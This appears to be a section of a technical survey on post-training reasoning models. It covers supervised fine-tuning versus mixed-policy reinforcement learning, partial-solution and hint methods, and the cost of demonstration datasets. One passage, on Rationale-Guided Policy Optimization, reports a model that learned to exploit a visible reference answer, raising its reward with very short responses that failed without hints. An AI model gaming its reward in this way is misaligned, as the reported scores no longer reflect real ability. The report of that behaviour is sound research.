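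Whether the two-stage method uses less compute than LUFFY depends on how long the second stage lasts. Limozin and colleagues cut that stage from 500 updates to 50, with a higher learning rate, and the model still scored 55.6 in maths. They estimate that this took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, against 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. On the same basis, the full 500 updates would take roughly 14 × 10¹⁹, about twice as much as LUFFY. Most of the benefit comes early, so the short version gives more improvement for the compute it uses.

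The rebuttal covers only two models and maths training, and its rerun of LUFFY used one random seed. The exact fine-tuning settings behind ReLIFT and HPT are not public, so it is an assumption that the same bugs affected them. Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether mixing would help when added to good fine-tuning, since the mixed-policy papers present their methods as replacements for it. Even so, the gaps are many times larger than the variation in the corrected fine-tuning scores, which was only a few tenths of a point across three runs.

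The old scores still appear in later papers. *MOER* came out in October 2026, six months after the correction, and its table repeats exactly Yan and colleagues' scores for fine-tuning, the imitation loss, and fine-tuning then GRPO. It presents 49.1 in maths as a new best among mixed-policy methods, but corrected fine-tuning alone scores 3 points higher. When a paper claims that a new method beats fine-tuning on this benchmark, a fine-tuning score near 44 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with these demonstrations almost certainly comes from the faulty software.

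### Getting the order and timing right

Ding and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a different way in December 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 demonstrations, fitted curves to accuracy against computing power, and extrapolated to find each method's ceiling. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning had the highest ceiling. LUFFY had the best ceiling of the three mixed-policy methods at 72.7, slightly below 74.3 for pure reinforcement learning, and SRFT was too unstable to fit. The mixed-policy runs had demonstrations for only 37,000 questions, so part of the difference comes from the amount of data. LUFFY and HPT did learn efficiently when training started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is already strong at maths and is the model on which most mixed-policy papers report their results.

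When fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, developers must decide when to stop it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that thorough fine-tuning gave better final results in maths, while a single light pass worked better for teaching a model to call software tools. In one of their experiments, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuning first gave a worse result than pure reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues recommend switching to reinforcement learning when the loss on held-out demonstrations has levelled off or just begun to rise.

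Accuracy after fine-tuning is a poor guide to when to switch to reinforcement learning. Kang et al., in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that training only on short examples could improve the fine-tuned model's score but often led to a worse score after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out examples and pass@k at large k predicted the final result much better. They also found that, for the same amount of fine-tuning, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, so developers who pay per demonstration could spend less.

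## Using only part of an expert solution

Fine-tuning on complete demonstrations trains the policy on every token the expert wrote. Other methods use less of the solution, such as its opening or a one-sentence hint, and have the policy write the rest, so it trains mostly on its own text. But the policy may improve on questions that come with this help without improving on the same questions when the help is removed.

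### What makes a solution worth training on

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ExPO* that expert demonstrations are often ineffective as positive examples in reinforcement learning. They give two conditions that a useful positive example should meet.

First, the example should be likely under the current policy. Their argument looks at a single update. If the example has reasoning c and a correct answer a, its direct contribution to the policy's accuracy is proportional to

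π(c, a | q) × ‖∇ log π(c, a | q)‖²

so an example that the policy would almost never write contributes almost nothing. Small differences per token add up quickly. A 500-token solution in which every token has a 98% chance is about 10¹⁸ times more likely than one in which every token has a 90% chance. All long texts have tiny probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues use the condition only to compare examples.

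Second, the reasoning should make the right answer more likely. If a* is the reference answer, reasoning c₁ is better than c₂ when

π(a* | q, c₁) > π(a* | q, c₂)

The probability that the policy assigns to the right answer after an attempt can be used to rank attempts even when every attempt in the group is wrong. If that probability is 5% after one failed attempt and 1% after another, the first attempt is the better one to reinforce.

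The argument for the first condition assumes that an update on one solution has little effect on other solutions, which looks doubtful over a whole training run. In Limozin and colleagues' corrected experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1 text that it was unlikely to produce itself greatly improved its performance on benchmark questions outside the training set. The case for the first condition is more convincing for demonstrations used inside reinforcement learning than for a separate fine-tuning stage.

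ExPO meets both conditions by giving the policy the question and its reference answer, asking for an explanation, and using that explanation as the positive example. The method needs only an answer key, and Zhou and colleagues report that it outperformed methods using expert demonstrations on the hardest level of the MATH dataset. However, checking the final answer cannot catch an explanation with bad reasoning, because the policy was given the answer beforehand.

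### Starting partway through a solution

*Reuse your FLOPs* introduces PrefixRL, which takes one correct solution to each hard question and cuts it at several points to get openings of different lengths. The policy receives the question and one of these openings, writes the rest, and earns the usual reward for a correct final answer. The gradient covers only the part the policy wrote, so training never teaches it to reproduce the opening. Training also includes the original questions without an opening.

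Accuracy can depend sharply on the length of the opening. On five example problems, it stayed near zero until the opening included the key idea, then jumped. *KnowRL* (2026) reports the same kind of jump with hints. PrefixRL therefore uses lengths at which the base model succeeds reasonably often.

The method needs a correct solution for every question it helps with, but the solution doesn't have to come from an expert. In the main experiments, the base model, a Llama-3.1-8B distilled from another model, attempted each question until it succeeded. If the model solves a question with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or 1,000 when p is 0.001. Openings of solutions written by a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gave similar gains.

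PrefixRL reached the same training reward as fine-tuning on those solutions and then applying reinforcement learning, but with half the computation, even including the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the original training questions was more than 45 percentage points higher than that baseline's. With equal computation, its pass@1 on AIME 2025 was 12% higher.

*POPE* (2026) also starts the policy from the opening of a reference solution. According to *KnowRL*, *POPE* uses importance scores for individual tokens to choose the opening, but still reveals a fixed proportion of the solution. QuestA, an earlier method, also reveals a fixed proportion.

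A fixed proportion can suit a weak model poorly. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested QuestA with the first half of each expert solution. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 44.1 with QuestA, up from 42.8 with GRPO, but Llama-3.1-8B's was 19.0, down from 20.6. They suggest that the Llama model struggled to finish correctly even from halfway.

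### Borrowing steps, tokens or examples

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the whole expert solution but uses it to compute a reward. It splits the solution into steps. At each step, the policy generates its own reasoning and then writes the next step. The reward for the written step is 2M/T, where M is the length of the text that matches the expert's step and T is the combined length of the two steps. If the two steps have 25 and 20 words and 18 words match, the reward is 36/45, or 0.8.

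The rewards usually differ between rollouts even when none would reach the right answer, so the policy still gets a training signal. The method discards examples whose rewards barely vary. It needs a complete expert solution for every question. Similarity to the expert's text is also an imperfect measure of good mathematics, since a step with one wrong minus sign would get almost the full reward, while a valid alternative approach could get a low one.

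Jiang and colleagues' own method, MENTOR, brings in the expert where the policy is uncertain. It draws each token from a mixture of the two models:

(1 − w) × policy's probability + w × expert's probability, with w = min(1, H/γ)

H is the policy's entropy at that token and γ is a cut-off taken from the entropies in the batch. If γ is 1, the expert has a weight of 0.06 when the policy gives one token a 99% probability, and 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two tokens. A mixed rollout that scores above the average of the policy's own rollouts gets a positive advantage, and other mixed rollouts get zero. The weight on mixed rollouts shrinks during training.

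MENTOR needs an answer key but no stored solutions. The expert must run throughout training and have the same token vocabulary as the policy. The vocabulary requirement rules out many pairings, including DeepSeek-R1 with the Qwen models in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,889 MATH questions. MENTOR averaged 46.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8 for both GRPO and LUFFY. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 77.1% of AMC problems, compared with 66.3% for the base model. The trained model learned to verify its work as the expert does, but used "wait" and "okay" less often than the LUFFY model did. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jiang and colleagues switched to easier questions because the model could not learn from MATH with plain GRPO, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions that this model never solves.

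Another option is to show the policy a worked solution to a different question. *Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ICPO, which puts a random example from the 7,500 solved problems in the MATH training set before the question. If the resulting attempt is correct, it replaces one of the eight ordinary rollouts. The training questions need only an answer key. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 48.4 with GRPO to 52.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 63.5 to 65.7 for Qwen3-8B. Doubling GRPO's rollouts to 16 gave 50.7 and 64.3, so extra rollouts without examples achieved part of the gain.

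### Hints

*KnowRL* proposes a hint method and sorts earlier ones into three types: fixed openings of a solution, openings whose length adapts to the policy, and abstract hints that describe a concept or plan. Abstract hints can come from a stronger model or from the policy itself. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses hints that the policy wrote before training. When every rollout for a question fails, it adds a hint and samples another group of rollouts.

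Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, have the policy write new hints during training, a method they call SAGE. The policy condenses a reference solution into a plan. If all eight rollouts fail without a hint, SAGE tries up to three hint levels, each more detailed than the last, and stops when an attempt succeeds. The method still needs a worked solution for each hard question.

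HiLL, the method in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate model to write the hints. This hinter takes the question, one of the policy's failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy makes eight attempts with each hint, and the results are used to train both models. HiLL resembles methods that use critiques because the hinter works from a failed attempt, but the hinter is also given the reference solution.

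Both papers use the same 15,000 training questions, and the baseline scores in HiLL's table come from Liao and colleagues. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks, and the models receive no hints at test time. Scaf-GRPO gets its hints from GPT-5.2.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training time on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 37.8 | – |
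| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 1× |
| LUFFY | 14.7 | 41.7 | 1.2× |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 41.0 | 1.5× |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 | 2.3× |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 | 2.6× |

Hints from GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, did not help on average. Liao and colleagues suspect that the hints revealed too much. A hint is most useful to GRPO when the policy succeeds about half the time with it, because that makes a mix of right and wrong rollouts most likely. The right amount of help changes as the policy improves, which favours writing new hints during training.

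SAGE helped most where GRPO left the most questions without a single correct rollout during training. With the Llama model, SAGE reduced the share of such questions from 40.2% to 30.0%. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share was only 1.3% under GRPO. A faster version of SAGE, which chooses each hint level from the previous pass over the data, takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO and averaged 41.9 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

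### One question with a prefix and with a hint

Xia and colleagues give this question as an example. A segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis. One line joins P(0, 1) to A and another joins Q(1, 2) to B. What is the equation of the curve traced by their intersection? An expert might write:

1. Let A = (a, 0) and B = (a + 1, 0).
2. The line PA is x = a(1 − y).
3. The line QB is x = 1 + a(2 − y)/2.
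4. At the intersection these are equal, so a = −2/y.
5. Substituting this into step 2 gives y = 2/(2 − x).

If all eight unaided attempts fail, a prefix method would give the policy, say, steps 1 to 3 of the expert solution as the start of its answer. Suppose three of eight continuations then reach the right equation. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and each failure −0.375. The update affects only the text from step 4 onwards, so it trains the policy to do the algebra but doesn't directly train it to introduce a.

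A hint goes into the question instead, and the policy writes the whole solution. HiLL's hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. One of eight attempts with this hint succeeded, which gives that attempt an advantage of 0.875 before any division by the standard deviation. The update now also reinforces the opening steps, but for a question that mentions a parameter.

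When Xia and colleagues trained the hinter only to produce groups with mixed results, it wrote a 108-word hint for the same question. The hint defined the coordinates of A and B and included an instruction to write both line equations, which covers most of steps 1 to 3. With this hint, the policy succeeded in three of eight attempts.

### When success with hints does not carry over

Suppose the policy introduces a parameter once in a thousand attempts, and finishes correctly a quarter of the time when it does. Its unaided success rate is 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.025%. If training with hints raises the rate of correct finishes to 90% but doesn't make the policy introduce the parameter more often, the policy will do well on hinted questions. Its unaided success rate will still be only 0.09%, and more than 99% of its groups of eight unaided attempts will contain no correct answer.

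*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* simulates an extreme case in which a policy always sees the full reference solution during training. The policy learned to use the answer in the solution, and without the solution its accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing. The paper found similar behaviour in an actual language model. When the model trained with full solutions in view, its reward rose quickly while it gave very short answers, and it did poorly on validation questions without hints.

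Less revealing hints can also hurt training. In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with hints that the policy wrote from reference solutions. They found that the gradients from hinted and unaided attempts were often nearly at right angles, so progress on one did little to improve the other. Using several hints per failed question sped up early progress on unhinted questions, but accuracy later fell. With one hint, progress was slower but continued.

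PrefixRL is the main evidence on the other side. In the version that trained only on questions with solution openings attached, the model improved substantially on the original questions without them. *Reuse your FLOPs* calls this back-generalization. The model could also learn to reject a poor strategy in an opening, so it did more than learn to copy the openings.

These results can both be right. In the main PrefixRL experiments, the openings came from the base model's own solutions, which it could already produce occasionally. PrefixRL also mixes longer and shorter openings, which lets the policy learn the end of a solution before it has to find the beginning. A hint that contains the answer doesn't have to come from a solution the model could produce, or be given in a mix of lengths. No experiment here compares the two kinds of help under the same conditions, so this explanation is still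 a guess.

### Reducing dependence on hints

Wang, Li and colleagues' method, HATCH, gives hinted attempts less weight as unaided attempts begin to provide a signal. Let p be the number of all-wrong groups divided by the number of all-wrong and mixed groups, both counted without hints and smoothed over recent updates. HATCH multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by

β = κp⁵, limited to between 0 and 1

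where κ sets the overall strength. If κ is 1, the weight is 0.33 when 80% of these groups are all wrong and 0.03 when half are. HATCH also trains the policy to write better hints, and removes any part of the hint-writing update that works against solving questions.

They tested several ways of weighting the hinted attempts on Qwen3-8B, with nine maths benchmarks and no hints at test time:

| Training | Average score |
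|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 |
| GRPO without hints | 47.6 |
| Hints at constant weight | 45.0 |
| Hints with linear decay | 48.3 |
| Hints with staged exponential decay | 51.3 |
| HATCH | 53.8 |

With the hints' weight held constant, the model did worse than with plain GRPO. This is the clearest evidence here that hints can do harm even when they do not contain the full solution. The benefit of annealing is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 0.8 points in the main comparison. HATCH also scored higher than HiLL (49.4) and QuestA (49.1) in Wang, Li and colleagues' runs of those methods. It still needs a reference solution for every question on which all unaided attempts fail.

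HiLL tries to choose hints that the policy will not come to depend on. Xia and colleagues define a solution's hint reliance, ρ, as its log-probability with the hint minus its log-probability without it. Averaging ρ over the correct hinted solutions gives a lower limit on unaided success:

unaided success rate ≥ hinted success rate × e^(−ρ)

If the policy succeeds half the time with a hint, its success rate without the hint must be at least 18% when ρ is 1, but this guaranteed minimum drops to 0.3% when ρ is 5. The hinter's reward is the probability of a mixed group multiplied by a transfer weight, e^(−ρ/0.3), where ρ is now an average per token.

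For the sliding segment, the short hint has a success rate of 1/8, which gives a 0.66 chance of a mixed group. The long hint has a success rate of 3/8, which gives a 0.98 chance. The long hint is the better choice unless the transfer weight is applied and the short hint's reliance is at least 0.12 lower per token.

Adding the transfer weight raised the average from 23.7 to 24.6 on the Llama model and from 42.7 to 44.2 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gains are modest, and Xia and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its benchmark accuracy, which makes small differences less reliable.

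Averaging over tokens also weakens the guarantee. A 1,000-token solution with a reliance of just 0.01 per token has a total reliance of 10, so its guaranteed success rate is close to zero. A hint that reveals the answer may change only the last few tokens, so it can have a low average reliance. One of Xia and colleagues' examples seems to show this. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and the HiLL hint gives the result as just above 25, when the correct answer is exactly 25. HiLL is supposed to reject hints that leak the answer, but it did not reject this one.

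*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* trains on the question without hints. It uses segments of the reference solution as hints, revealing one more after each pass in which the policy fails and hiding one after each pass in which it succeeds. If a hinted attempt scores higher than every unaided attempt, the policy learns to reproduce it from the question alone. In the simulation, accuracy on hard questions was 99.5%, compared with 0% for GRPO, even though some reference solutions contained errors. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average over four maths benchmarks was 26.8, compared with 19.7 for GRPO.

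Removing the hint before the update can lower scores, though. When Liao and colleagues tried it in SAGE, the average score for Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 59.2 to 56.5. They changed the prompt for the whole group of rollouts, whereas *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* imitates only hinted attempts that beat the unaided ones. That filter may explain why the results differ.

Another way to avoid hinted questions is to put the hints into demonstrations before training starts. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) use a tutor model to monitor a stronger model as it solves a problem. When the stronger model gets stuck, the tutor cuts the solution back to its last useful step and inserts a hint in the same style. A smaller model then learns from the repaired solutions through ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 64.4% on AIME problems, compared with 60.6%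 after fine-tuning on unrepaired solutions. The method uses two stronger models and a reference solution for every problem, so it improves the demonstrations but doesn't make them easier to produce.

Most of these comparisons, including those for MENTOR, SAGE, HiLL and HATCH, leave out the baseline that did best in the previous section, fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Huang and colleagues include it, but their score of 49.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is well below the 57.0 that Limozin and colleagues obtained with working software, while ICPO reached 53.2. PrefixRL beat a version of this baseline that was fine-tuned on only one solution per hard question. *Reuse your FLOPs* acknowledges that fine-tuning would need a much larger set to avoid losing diversity. The case for using partial solutions is therefore strongest when correct solutions are scarce.

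## What a set of demonstrations costs

The cost of the curation that Zhang and colleagues object to depends mainly on who writes the solutions. A stronger model can write one for about ten cents, while a human expert may charge hundreds of dollars. The steps are the same either way. The builder finds questions, establishes an answer key for each, produces solutions, checks them, discards the bad and overlong ones, and starts again once the model has outgrown the set. As a formula:

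cost = r × (n / y) × [ q + k + m(s + v) ]

Here n is the number of usable demonstrations and y is the share of questions that end up with one. Each question costs q to find and k to supply with an answer key. The expert writes m solutions per question, each costing s to produce and v to check. The builder has to make the set r times. If only a quarter of the questions yield a usable solution, y is 1/4 and the builder pays for four questions per demonstration.

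Plain RLVR also incurs the costs q and k, so the extra cost of demonstrations is r × (n / y) × m(s + v).

### Solutions from a stronger model

Yan and colleagues got LUFFY's demonstrations for free from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public dataset. They took 94,000 questions with DeepSeek-R1 solutions, then removed the solutions that a checking program marked wrong and those longer than 8,192 tokens, which left about 45,000.

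For *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had DeepSeek's R1 write 800,000 solutions to 400,000 maths problems. Each H100 (a data-centre GPU) produced 15 solutions an hour at first, and 25 after a change of software, so the job took between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face used its own cluster and published no price. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumes in its own accounts, the job would cost $64,000 to $107,000, or 8 to 13 cents per solution.

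R1 solved 55% of the problems at least once. If that share also holds for the part of the dataset that Yan and colleagues used, their 94,000 questions are what remained of about 171,000. Only 26% of those 171,000 ended up with a usable demonstration. With two solutions per question, and a program doing the checking at almost no cost, the extra cost of LUFFY's set comes to

(45,000 / 0.263) × 2 × $0.08 ≈ $27,000

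or about $46,000 at the slower rate. That is between 60 cents and a dollar per demonstration. In GPU time it is roughly 14,000 to 23,000 hours, while LUFFY's 500-update training run took 616. If the GPUs are comparable, making the demonstrations from scratch would have used more than twenty times as much computing as training on them. The GPU-hours that Yan and colleagues report for each method cover only the training.

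The length filter probably removed many of the most useful questions. Hugging Face found that R1 could solve only 75% of problems in under 8,000 tokens, and that most of the rest needed the full 16,000 it was allowed. A limit of 8,192 tokens therefore mainly removes the hard questions that need demonstrations most. Yan and colleagues don't report how many solutions each filter removed.

Automatic checking was cheap but made mistakes. Some answer keys were empty or in a form the program could not read. Hugging Face had a second model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compare some of the rejected answers with the key, which recovered 28,000 problems. Hugging Face also had to repair the checker, which mishandled lists and answers written in words. When R1 had written several correct solutions to a problem, using a reward model to choose the best gave no better results than choosing one at random.

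### What DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek's own figures suggest that solutions can be several times cheaper. The appendices of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) break down the training cost, again at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 69% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 3% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 28% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 100% |

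The $10,000 covered about 805,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning solutions. That is at least 120 finished solutions per GPU-hour, nearly five times Hugging Face's best rate, presumably because DeepSeek runs its own model more efficiently. At that rate, the solutions behind LUFFY's set would have cost less than $6,000.

Solutions are cheap to generate once a suitable expert exists, but the $10,000 covers only GPU rental. It excludes the pay of the people who rewrote and checked some of the examples, and the cost of the models that wrote them. R1's starting demonstrations came from R1-Zero, which accounts for most of the total cost. R1-Zero was built on a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that pretraining it cost around $5.3 million.

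Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained R1-Zero without demonstrations. They applied GRPO directly to the base model and rewarded correct answers and correct format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek made the starting demonstrations for R1 by collecting thousands of questions, sampling several R1-Zero solutions to each, and keeping those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3 then tidied the text and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a model imitated their examples to produce more, and people checked the results.

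Fine-tuning on the demonstrations raised R1's score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, from 46.6 to 71.7, but lowered its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 77.9% to 59.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the demonstration set. Reinforcement learning brought AIME accuracy back up to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%.

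Guo and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, not on large-scale human annotation. Their evidence is good for a base model with 671 billion parameters but much weaker for small models. DeepSeek trained its own small models by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 examples.

The questions and the checker still cost money. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 competitive programming problems from two websites that do not publish their test cases. It had a model write programs that generate tests, discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and then selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed. This work is part of k in the formula, and a developer pays for it even without using demonstrations.

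### Are small, carefully chosen sets cheaper?

Two papers from early 2025 suggested that about a thousand demonstrations might be enough. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by Google's Gemini. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

The saving was mostly in training, because Gemini had written solutions to the whole pool before the selection began:

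| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 16 sources | 59,029 |
| After removing failed requests to Gemini | 54,116 |
| After removing badly formatted questions | 51,581 |
| After removing questions that either of two Qwen models solved | 24,496 |
| After sampling across subjects, favouring long solutions | 1,000 |

At 8 cents per solution, the pool would cost about $4,700, or $4.70 for each demonstration kept. LUFFY's set costs more in total but less per demonstration. Choosing the 1,000 demonstrations at random, by length alone or by diversity alone gave AIME results about 30% worse on average than the set kept. Training on the full pool brought no substantial gain over that set.

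Selecting the examples for *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took far more computation. Its model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on 817 examples. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models several times on the rest and kept the problems on which even these models did badly. Even at one attempt per problem, the first stage took more than 12,000 attempts for each problem kept. Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples are enough when pretraining has already given the model the relevant knowledge, because the examples only show it how to use what it knows. If so, small sets should work worst in subjects that pretraining covered thinly.

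Larger sets still give better results for those who can afford them. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The s1 model scored 56.7%, even with a technique that lengthens its reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on several public datasets, and their own large set gave better results than both LIMO and an improved version of the s1 set.

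Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which curation steps were worth doing. In each, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in maths, code and science.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing question sources | The best source of code questions beat the worst by 17 points, and mixing two sources beat mixing sixteen by 5 |
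| Filtering questions | Keeping the questions that a model rated hardest, or answered at greatest length, added 4 to 6 points in maths and code |
| Solutions per question | Sixteen solutions to each question worked about as well as a larger number of different questions |
| Filtering solutions | No method clearly beat keeping everything |
| Choosing the expert | QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1 by 2 to 3 points, despite lower scores of its own on several benchmarks |

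The lower rows suggest ways to save money. Reusing a question sixteen times spreads q and k over sixteen demonstrations. QwQ-32B is also much easier to host than R1, which Hugging Face had to run on two machines with eight GPUs each. And if wrong solutions do little harm, the builder can skip checking and keep nearly all of them. In maths, filtering the solutions with a GPT model gave an average score of 40.0, against 41.6 for a random sample of the same size. Muennighoff and colleagues also tolerated errors in s1, where their grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct.

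These results apply to fine-tuning. In LUFFY, a wrong demonstration would earn a reward of 0, so adding it to a group of all-wrong solutions would provide no learning signal. Fine-tuning followed by GRPO, which did best in Limozin and colleagues' corrected comparison, may therefore also need less data filtering than LUFFY. Their comparison used Yan and colleagues' filtered set, so it didn't test this directly.

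Working out how best to build a dataset also costs money. Guha and colleagues tried 62 question sources and had R1 write up to 31,600 solutions for each, or about 2 million in all. At Hugging Face's faster rate, that would take around 78,000 GPU-hours and cost $157,000, which is more than the cost of generating the solutions in OpenR1-Math. Others can now use the findings for free. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are maths. The maths part started from 3 million questions, but with sixteen solutions to each question, it needs only about 53,000 of them.

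### Solutions from paid experts

The best public price figures for human work come from interviews that Barber and Denain conducted for Epoch AI around the start of 2026. They spoke to 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build reinforcement learning environments. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Each task in it has an instruction and an automatic grader.

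Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, or in rare cases $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

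None of this is the price of a demonstration. A task with a grader is the equivalent of a question with an answer key, so these are costs of plain RLVR. But they give a rough idea of what skilled people charge for work of this kind. Suppose a checked, worked solution costs $200, the bottom of the range, and that none has to be thrown away. A set the size of LUFFY's then looks like this:

| | Stronger model | Paid experts |
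|---|---|---|
| Usable demonstrations (n) | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Share of questions that yield one (y) | 26% | 100% |
| Question and answer key (q + k) | free from public sources | $200 |
| Solutions per question (m) | 2 | 1 |
| Producing and checking one solution (s + v) | 8–13 cents | $200 |
| Extra cost of demonstrations | $27,000–46,000 | $9 million |

The experts' solutions cost about 200 to 330 times as much as the model's. At $2,000 each, they would cost $90 million. Plain RLVR would also need the questions and answer keys in the right-hand column, which cost another $9 million, so demonstrations double the data bill. A thousand demonstrations would cost $200,000, which explains the appeal of small sets in specialist fields. But s1 and LIMO chose their examples from huge pools of existing problems, and a specialist field may not have such a pool.

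Supervising the experts adds to the cost. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the hard part is making sure contractors are motivated and are not having a language model do the work. The risk that they use a model is greater for written solutions than for most tasks, because language models readily produce them.

Whether $200 is expensive also depends on how much developers spend on computing for each task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that one training run spends $480 on a long task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in making their price look low next to computing costs, but the arithmetic is useful. If all 64 attempts fail, the $480 is wasted, so a $200 demonstration that prevented this would pay for itself in a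 single run.

At the same price per token, eight attempts at a maths question cost only 34 cents if each is about 2,800 tokens long, the average answer length of the LUFFY model, so no developer would pay $200 to keep those attempts from being wasted.

### When the extra cost is worth worrying about

Demonstrations add little to curation costs in mathematics and competitive programming. Solutions from strong open models are free to download, and a program can check them against answer keys that RLVR needs anyway. The developer only has to run the checker and a length filter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists expert annotations and step-by-step reasoning traces among the high-cost kinds of supervision. That is true of traces written by people, but a trace from R1 costs less than a dollar.

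The complaint is much stronger at the frontier, because there is no better model to copy. A developer can still sample its own model many times and keep the rare successes, but the cost depends on how rare they are. At 8 cents per attempt, a solution the model finds once in 100 attempts costs $8 on average. One it finds once in 2,500 attempts costs $200, as much as the expert in the table. If successes are rarer than that, the expert is cheaper, provided the expert can solve the problem.

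Laboratories sometimes pay for a demonstration without meaning to. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they want the model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be faulty, and one way to rule this out is to have a second annotator solve it without seeing the answer. If the laboratory keeps that annotator's work, it has a demonstration for a question on which every attempt by the model failed, and it has already paid for that work as part of plain RLVR.

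In fields without automatic checking, checking a legal argument or an engineering design takes an expert's time, so v rises from almost nothing to something close to s. Plain RLVR cannot run in these fields because it has no reward. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that fine-tuning is more practical when good examples are fairly easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build. Demonstrations in such a field may be expensive and still be the cheapest way to train the model.

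Both methods need new data as the model improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves about 70% of its attempts, and a demonstration of that task has lost most of its value by then. Both kinds of training then need harder questions with new answer keys, but demonstrations also need new solutions and, if the policy has caught up with the expert, a new expert. Guha and colleagues' project went through four generations of data, from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million, and AIME 2024 accuracy for models of the same size rose from 14.3% to 69.0%. Methods such as Critique-GRPO don't need a stock of solutions, but the critic (the model that writes the critiques) has to run throughout training, which takes compute.

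### What developers do now

Most of the documented recipes begin with demonstrations of some kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that many developers first fine-tune on heavily filtered reasoning from existing models, which gives good behaviour quickly, before they use reinforcement learning. It also says that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed DeepSeek's recipe. It puts the starting set for DeepSeek's R1 at more than 100,000 samples, though DeepSeek's own figure is in the thousands.

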